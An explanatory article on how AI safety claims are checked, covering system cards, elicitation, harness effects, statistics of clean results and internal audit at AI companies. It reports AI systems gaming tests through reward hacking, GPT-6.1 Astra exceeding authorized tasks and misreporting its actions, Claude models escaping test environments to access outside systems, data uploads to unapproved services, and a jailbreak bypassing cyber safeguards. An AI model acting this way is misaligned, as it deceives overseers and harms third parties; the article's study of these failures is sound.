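# How AI Safety Claims Are Checked, from Company Self-Reports to Formal External Audit

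## Safety claims and the questions a check must answer

A safety claim is a statement about safety that an AI company wants others to rely on, such as that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that the company followed its own safety policy. Companies publish many of these claims in system cards, the documents that come out with a new model and report its tests and the company's conclusions. Customers, investors, insurers and governments act on these claims, but most of them cannot repeat the tests, so other people check the claims for them. These checkers include a second team in the company, outside testers, outside reviewers, and auditors in the formal sense used in accounting. They have access to different information and different reasons to be candid, so a favorable verdict from one may be much weaker evidence than the same verdict from another.

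Take an invented claim, in the style of a system card:

> In our tests the model could not carry out a network intrusion without human help, and the released version refuses such requests.

A network intrusion means breaking into an organization's computers and moving from machine to machine until the intruder reaches something valuable. The sentence makes one claim about the model's ability and another about a safeguard, its refusals. The refusals matter little if the model lacks the ability, but if it has the ability, they may be all that stops the released model from helping an intruder. Anyone deciding whether to believe the sentence has five questions to answer.

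### Five questions

*Did the company produce the figure as described?* The words "could not" rest on a figure, such as no successes in ten attempts. Suppose the logs show that the practice network crashed during four of those attempts, and that the scoring script counted each crash as a failure by the model. The company would then have reported ten attempts when it had only six real ones, even though nobody lied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how outsiders might audit the leading AI developers. One method it lists is to rerun a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff conducted them as described.

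*Would the test have shown the danger if it were there?* A finding that a model can't do something depends on how hard the testers tried to get it to. Specialists call this effort elicitation, which includes the tools, prompts, time and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated corporate network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI researchers varied the number of tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) that a model could use in each run. No model finished the attack until they allowed at least 30 million. A company that stopped its runs at 10 million could have truthfully reported that its model failed, even if the model would have succeeded with a higher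 limit.

A bare "could not" also leaves out how close the model came. In one round of this test, AISI found that the best model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The budget affects results on shorter tasks too. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises took at least 10 million tokens to solve. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI therefore wants testers to check whether the score has stopped rising, because a score that is still rising when the run ends is a lower bound on what the model can do.

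*Is the tested system the one in use?* Testers may give the model only a command line, while the released product can also search the web and run code on other machines. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish the AI model, meaning its weights and architecture, from the AI system, which adds the standing instructions, databases and surrounding software that shape what the model does. In their example, a model with no hacking ability of its own may become part of a dangerous system if its standing instructions contain the documentation of an attack program. A company can also change the system's behavior without changing the model, by relaxing a filter or routing some users' requests to a different model, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

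*Did the company leave out anything relevant?* The example claim covers "the released version." It would still be true if the company also gave a few security firms a version that refuses fewer requests and let its own engineers use one that never refuses. AI developers commonly run several versions at once, including preview builds for partners, variants for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. Omissions are unusually hard to catch because a checker can find no errors in any document the company supplied and still miss the one system that mattered.

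*Does the conclusion follow?* The testers asked whether the model could break in "without human help," but a criminal using the model would provide that help. The test provides no evidence about how much faster a moderately skilled attacker would work with the model, so a reader who concludes that it is no use to hackers is going beyond what the company tested. Readers can make a similar mistake about the refusals. A model that turns down a request to attack a network may still answer a dozen harmless-looking requests that add up to the attack, and Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses in a plain chat may still enable harm inside software that chains many of its actions together. They use "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating evidence about a part, such as one model tested alone, as though it settled the question about the whole.

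### Words for checking

People in the field use terms such as "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as "third-party AI assessment." Sharkey and colleagues count tests for dangerous abilities as part of auditing even where there is no agreed standard to audit against. The journalist Krywko observed in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit. Readers therefore learn little from the word "audited" in a press release unless the company explains what the auditor did.

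Brundage and colleagues define four terms. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A checker who reruns the ten intrusion attempts to see whether the model fails all ten is verifying. *Evaluation* is measuring or analyzing the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. A tester who finds out how far the model gets into a network is evaluating, whether or not the company has made a claim about it. An *assessment* is any activity that involves either or both, and it can be quite informal. An *audit* is a narrower activity in which a qualified person systematically reviews evidence about an organization (its activities, records, technology and claims) to assure others that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

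Standards matter because a company can make its claims easy to verify by making them empty. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system." An auditor could confirm that and learn nothing about the system's safety. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on technology policy, makes the same distinction in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024). Outsiders can verify what a developer says about its system, or they can measure the system against an external benchmark.

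*Assurance* is the degree of justified confidence that a check gives people who did not carry it out. Brundage and colleagues say it depends on the audit's scope, access and methods, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade it.

### Who checks, and what they can see

In an internal review, people at the company who did not produce the claim examine it. For example, a second team might reread the intrusion logs. In outside testing, an organization other than the developer runs its own tests on the model. In an outside review, an outside organization examines the developer's evidence and reasoning, without necessarily running tests. An audit can include any of this work, but the auditor measures the company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others may rely on.

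These kinds of check are hard to rank. Company staff usually see far more than outsiders do, but they have more reason to judge it favorably. Outsiders may have no stake in the result but lack the access needed to judge the risk. The checks can also build on one another. NTIA notes that a company's internal assessments can become a main object of study for independent evaluators, to the extent that the company makes them available.

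The terms black-box, gray-box and white-box describe how much access a tester has to the model itself. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. In the intrusion example, they give it a practice network and watch what it does. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have produced, which can show that it nearly complied with a request it refused. White-box access includes the weights and everything computed from them, so testers can retrain the model on hacking exercises to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Authors draw the lines between these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows that a black-box tester may sometimes read the model's chain of thought,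 the reasoning it writes out before it answers, whereas the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* lists chain of thought as an example of gray-box access. A report that says only "black-box" or "gray-box" therefore leaves unclear whether testers could read the chain of thought.

### What a pass is worth

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which evaluators fail to detect a dangerous ability that a model has. If a company claims its model lacks the ability, a false negative lets a false claim pass the check. The false negative rate largely determines how much a pass should raise confidence in the claim, and the increase can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

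The following numbers are invented. Suppose that companies make 1,000 safety claims, that 20% of them are false, and that a check passes 95% of the true ones. The share of false claims among those that pass is then

P(false | passed) = P(false) × P(pass | false) ÷ [P(false) × P(pass | false) + P(true) × P(pass | true)]

If 20% of safety claims are false, and a check passes 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, then the share of passed claims that are false is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.76), or 13.6%. If the check passes only 10% of the false claims, that share falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.76), or 2.6%.

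| Share of false claims that pass | True claims passed (of 800) | False claims passed (of 200) | False claims among all that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |

The check in the top row is equally likely to pass true and false claims, so a pass gives the reader no new information about whether a claim is true, even if the check took months and produced a long report. The check in the middle row catches four in ten false claims, but a pass lowers the reader's doubt only from 20% to 13.6%. Even if that check passed every true claim, 13.0% of the claims that passed would still be false. Nearly all the value of a pass comes from the checker's ability to fail false claims.

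Initial suspicion also matters. A reader who thinks half of all such claims are false would put the chance that a claim is false at 38.7% after the middle check and 9.5% after the strictest one.

A second check helps only if it can catch false claims that the first one misses. If two independent checks each pass 60% of false claims, 9.1% of the claims that pass both will be false. But if the second team repeats the first team's test with the same token limit, it will tend to pass the same false claims, and the share will stay close to the 13.6% left by one check. AISI's simulated network is an extreme example. If a model needs 30 million tokens to finish the attack, a test that stops at 10 million will pass the claim that the model cannot finish it, however many teams run the test.

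A real reader has no such table and must guess, from what the checker did, how often a false claim would get through. The five questions help the reader make that guess, because each unanswered question leaves a way for a false claim to pass.

### Why publication is no substitute

Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more than they do now, and they treat public disclosure as the baseline on which auditing builds. They give two reasons why public scrutiny of what companies publish cannot replace appointed checkers.

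Some details are rightly confidential. Full transcripts of a model moving through most of a corporate network would help attackers, and so would a list of the phrasings that get past its refusals. Developers already withhold details of how their models might contribute to chemical or biological weapons, on the grounds that those details could be misused.

The other reason is that much of the material means little without expert judgment, which more documents do not supply. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors first need access to the people who work at the company.

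## What companies report about their own models

Most other checks start from a company's own figures. The staff who build a model also choose the tests, run them and write the public system card. Readers seldom learn about most of the choices the staff make at each step.

### From test to sentence

The table shows one way the company could have arrived at the invented claim from the previous section, "In our tests the model could not carry out a network intrusion without human help." Someone who read only that claim would know none of the details in the right-hand column.

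| Stage | What the company did | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Staff used one of the four practice networks they had built | The other three, and why staff left them out |
| Elicitation | They gave the model a command line and 10 million tokens per run | Whether more tokens or better tools would have raised the result |
| Scoring | They counted a run as a success only if the model finished the whole attack | How far the model got, and how the script treated crashes and refusals |
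| Number of runs | They reported ten runs of the final version | Runs of earlier versions that went differently |
| Threshold | They treated a success rate above 20% as dangerous | When they settled on 20%, and who could change it |
| Sentence | They wrote "could not" | That the words stand for zero successes in ten |

A careful team could make all these choices in good faith, and the sentence would still mislead because each choice favors a reassuring result.

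### Faulty tasks and doubtful scores

A test makes a model look weaker than it is if some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common causes, such as wrong reference answers, missing files, unreliable tools, and scoring that demands details the task never mentioned. A few months earlier, OpenAI had found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. It audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. In the same year, it reported faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

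Scoring can go wrong even when the tasks are sound. A model may earn credit by exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the figure depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A scoring script may also record a refusal as a failure, for example when a model declines to attack a practice network, and the company then reports the refusal as a lack of skill.

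Companies sometimes use their own models to do the scoring. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads." The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate work by Claude, every figure is too high. The trend might still be reliable if the bias were constant, but not if the rater changed partway through. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the rated work is internal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out its case about the dangers of its models, also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

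### One model, two scores

The software around a model, called the harness, can matter more than any of this. It passes information to the model, gives it tools and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

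The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With that harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

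OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score," with no setup stated beside the number. News outlets then compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered. Its July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

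Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to see how well a model does with its maker's own tools. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the higher kind of score is the relevant one, since a determined attacker would use whatever setup worked best. But a company has much stronger commercial reasons to find the best setup for a famous puzzle benchmark than for a test of hacking or weapons work. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness compacted long runs, according to OpenAI, which concludes that testing without compaction would understate what some models can do.

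### How much a clean result rules out

Many safety claims rest on a test in which nothing bad happened. Suppose a company sends n harmful requests to a model, and its safeguard blocks all of them. Let p be the true rate at which the safeguard fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

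(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean trials.

The same reasoning applies to the invented model that failed all ten of its intrusion attempts. The approximation is rough for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate, so the model could still succeed on one attempt in four. If four of the ten runs were really crashes, as in the earlier example, the bound rises to 39%.

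Rates well below 1% can matter. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, a test of 300 such tasks would have a 47% chance of finding no cases, and it would take about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

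The bound also depends on the trials being independent and resembling what will happen in use. Three hundred rewordings of three requests are worth much closer to three trials than to 300. Attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so their requests are not a random sample. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a single attack pattern that got prohibited content out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted over many turns. Even if the model had refused every ordinary phrasing of those requests, that result would not have limited how often the attack could succeed.

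### Choosing which runs to report

Repeating a test makes a clean result stronger evidence only if the company reports every run. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each run of the test has a 20% chance of missing it. In five independent runs, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so a company that can choose which run to publish will usually have a clean one. If it had to publish all five, the chance that they all missed the ability would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

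In the previous section's invented example, one claim in five was false and the check passed 95% of the true ones. If companies report a single run, which misses the danger 20% of the time, 5% of the claims that pass are false. If they run the test five times and report only the best result, nearly every true claim passes, but so do about two-thirds of the false ones, and the share of false claims among those that pass rises to about 14%.

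A company's reported results can make its model look safer than it is without anyone intending it. When a run shows a danger, staff look for a bug in the test, and sometimes they find one. They have less reason to recheck a run that shows no danger. Every new snapshot of the model and every adjusted prompt also gives the company another chance to get a safe result. Readers can correct for this only if the company states how many runs it made and what happened to the ones it dropped.

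### One system card, sorted

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The table sorts the card's main conclusions about dangerous abilities, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and cyber safeguards by the support Anthropic cites in the executive summary.

| Anthropic's conclusion | Anthropic's own evidence | Outside support cited |
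|---|---|---|
| The model may help to make known chemical or biological weapons (a level Anthropic calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2) | Internal tests, in which it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 | None |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not brought a sustained doubling of the pace of development | Internal measures | Tests whose findings Anthropic calls consistent with this |
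| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | None |
| There is no sign that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Internal cyber tests | None |
| Its cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | The statement alone | None |

Only the conclusion about AI research has outside support, and that support is more limited than it appears in the table. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the claim about a doubling rests on Anthropic's internal measures. It did not assess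 the model's alignment either. The finding about jailbreaks is a clean result of the kind discussed above, and its value as evidence depends on how many people tried to break the safeguards, how skilled they were and how long they had.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the split between outside and internal testing harder to notice. It names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, and in the next sentence says that Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's strongest model yet on "our automated behavioral audit," which is the company's own test. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), published two months earlier, included an outside assessment by AISI, which judged that model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was already inside. Readers could compare that assessment with Anthropic's own account.

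The unflattering results in the Opus 5.5 card deserve more trust, since the company had no obvious reason to invent them. For example, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result doesn't describe the released product, which sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Assessing how the product handles such requests requires results for Opus 4.8 and for the rerouting mechanism.

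Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons for Opus 5.5 depends on a change in the wording of its threshold. The threshold used to describe a model that could significantly help people who want to make such weapons, and it now describes one that could stand in for scarce, world-class human expertise. The blogger thezvi noticed the change in *Claude Opus 4.8* and regards it as a weakening of the policy, because a model has to be more capable to meet the new description. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy itself and a clarification in the system card. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5's failures limit its ability to substitute for scarce expertise, but a model could fall short of that and still greatly help a competent chemist. Anthropic also lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the policy changes in its August Risk Report.

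Thresholds matter less when the tests can no longer distinguish between models. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's card, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated," meaning that models already score near the top, and that the company now decides by "vibes." That criticism is too harsh for Opus 5.5, since Anthropic cites internal measures of how fast its development is going. But those measures depend on judgments about how much of any speed-up to credit to AI, and outsiders don't have the data to redo the estimate.

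### How completely companies document their tests

Evaluation Cards, a public database from the research coalition EvalEval, collects reported test results for thousands of models and records what each report discloses about its setup. Only about 3% of the scores have complete setup documentation, which is a demanding standard. The rest lack at least one detail that another team would need to repeat the test. The figure covers both companies' own results and those of outside testers. The guide to the database also warns policymakers that a missing safety result is not evidence of safety.

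In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked companies about outside testing of a recent model before its release. xAI replied that it had commissioned none for the dangerous abilities the survey covered. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said that it intended to share its model with independent organizations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI listed several outside testers. It also said that it publishes excerpts from their reports and has the final say on what goes into its system cards, so it controls which outside findings appear there.

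In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how staff built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model performed and with what uncertainty, how people performed on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. A template helps companies report this information. OpenAI recommends that outside testers report much the same information, along with the number of retries, the cost of each success, and how they checked for reward hacking, refusals and deliberate underperformance by the model.

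If companies followed these lists, most of the information in the right-hand column of the first table would be public. STREAM doesn't test whether that information is true. A company could document a weak test perfectly, though readers could then see that it was weak.

### What a published figure is good for

Even a poorly documented self-report puts a claim on record under the company's name, and the company or others can later show that it was false. Anthropic has corrected its own system cards several times. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), it first wrote that the only data it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark, was the public training set. It later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. The scores came from a separate set on which it had not trained. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), it corrected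 one score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

Larger claims have changed too. In the Opus 5 card of July 24, Anthropic referred to its assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic went back through the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems, and reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. By September 1, when it published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low."

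False claims are easier to catch when they are specific. The statement about ARC-AGI-1 named a particular dataset, so checking the training records was enough to refute it. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is "low" is much harder to refute, because years without a catastrophe would be consistent with either a low or a moderate risk, and a single catastrophe could be bad luck.

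## Review by other teams inside the company

Before a company publishes a safety claim, teams other than the one that made it can check it. Large companies in many industries organize such checks using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set rules, watch the builders and challenge their judgments. The third is internal auditors, who evaluate whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work, and give assurance to the board of directors (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Reporting to the board makes it harder for the executives they examine to suppress a finding.

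The builders ran ten attempts to test the invented claim that a model could not break into a network without human help. A risk specialist might ask why they stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens, and object to the release until they tried longer runs. An internal auditor, who might never run the model, would check whether the specialist raised the point, whether anyone acted on it, and whether the company's rules required an answer before release.

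### Who reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's main reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders" that oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), the group can support a deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company resolves safety concerns.

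The Safety Advisory Group does the work of risk specialists, since it advises the executives and its members are themselves company leaders. It is less clear how often the group does this work. OpenAI requires a safety review before its own staff can use a model that has been in research, and another before release, but in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it says only that it "may" review its determinations with the group. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also begun preparing another version of the framework by August.

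Outsiders have trouble confirming even who assesses a company's models. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team a month earlier. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives much of the responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the rules in doubtful cases and receives reports of violations. An internal auditor in the Three Lines Model would do none of the first three jobs, because auditors can't credibly examine their own decisions. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them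 or who receives the results.

### One report, from draft to board

The policy describes how Anthropic reviews its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The steps below come from version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026.

1. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may then revise the report.
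3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any plans for development or deployment that depend on it.
4. After approving the report, those two send it to the board with their decision and the internal comments. The same package goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

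The reviewers receive a draft report. Anthropic doesn't specify whether they also open the logs or rerun any tests. If they only read the draft, they can judge whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but they won't learn, for example, that four of ten runs crashed unless the draft mentions it or one of them already knows.

The procedure handles dissent better. Internal comments accompany the report, so an objection that the drafters reject can still reach the chief executive and the directors in writing. But the directors normally see it only after the decision. They and the Trust must approve the report beforehand only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on a marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic does not list the internal comments among the contents of the public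 report, so its readers may never learn that anyone objected.

Anthropic staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one recipient is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those that Anthropic's investigation did not support. Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if the public version left out something important.

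Internal checks can also be very fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations of the company's Astra model from "the past few days." The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its framework. METR's outside test of Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 business days, though it addressed a different question.

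### A design for internal audit

Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's commenters are internal auditors, so both companies' published procedures leave the third part of the model largely unfilled. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development, with each stage producing documents for an overall report. Schuett later argued for an internal audit function at the companies that build the most advanced models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) described what this function would look like. They found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers covered governance as a whole, or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

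Their design comes down to four choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | The model; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who can approve or override a release | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and their findings go out of date fastest |
| Who does it | Employees; employees working with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees can see more with less risk of leaks, but the public trusts them less |
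| How often | Yearly; every three or six months; when something happens; continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up the time of the safety staff they examine |
| What to read | Policies and organization charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, test results and model weights | The most sensitive material is also the strongest evidence of how the controls work |

Governance audits are cheap, and their findings last because a company's lines of authority change less often than its models. But they can give false comfort, since an AI company could have an exemplary release procedure and a monitoring system that doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them in 2017. Boeing also had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, and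 auditors who looked at actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

Audits are harder to schedule for AI developers than for most companies. Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company audited yearly would release about three models between audits. Even a rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping yearly audits for governance and stable systems and adding automated monitoring for controls that change quickly, though somebody then has to check the monitors.

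Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The employees could handle the most sensitive material themselves and give the specialists checked answers about it. If auditors can't get technical evidence even under tight controls, Gomez and colleagues want them to say so and offer only limited assurance, a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" they give when they have enough evidence.

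The design is plausible, but its ratings of cost, disruption and shelf life are based on argument and on experience in other industries. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture an internal audit function, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize practices that don't work. Reporting to the board doesn't ensure, for example, that an auditor knows what a good test of hacking ability looks like.

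### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in those areas.

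The problem may have come with an improvement in the model's persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggests that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorized actions.

OpenAI did not release the model in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders could confirm this, but not the reason for it. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. Without the names and scores, readers can't tell how far the model fell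 short or whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard. Mint also cites AISI tests in which GPT-6 Astra, the earlier release, carried out simulated attacks that nobody had authorized, but those tests can't confirm what OpenAI found in its successor.

There is still some reason to believe OpenAI's account. The company announced that its new model was more deceptive than the old one a day before its annual developer conference, and inventing that would have hurt its own product's reputation. But the account also makes the company look careful, at a time when its chief executive had just joined calls for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI could have had commercial reasons for the delay as well.

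The case also reveals little about the review bodies, since none of these press accounts mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. The staff who ran the tests may have persuaded the executives on their own, or a reviewer may have overruled a team that wanted to release. OpenAI's staff may also have kept using the model after the release was shelved. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open the bar for internal use.

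Still, the decision is evidence that a model can fail OpenAI's internal checks. Outsiders don't know how often this happens, because they have no list of the models released despite a reviewer's objection.

### What insiders know, and what they do with it

Defenders of internal review argue that no outsider can know a company's systems as well as the staff who work with them every day. Staff remember why earlier tests failed and can check whether anyone fixed a problem. Gomez and colleagues list this continuity among the main benefits of employing auditors directly.

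Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under its scaling policy. The company found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days late. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had difficulty finding any of this.

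The same review shows the weakness of the arrangement: the company judges its own lapses and sets its own deadlines. Anthropic concluded that its lapses posed minimal risk. After missing an evaluation deadline, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its reason was that rushed testing was worse testing, which may well be true.

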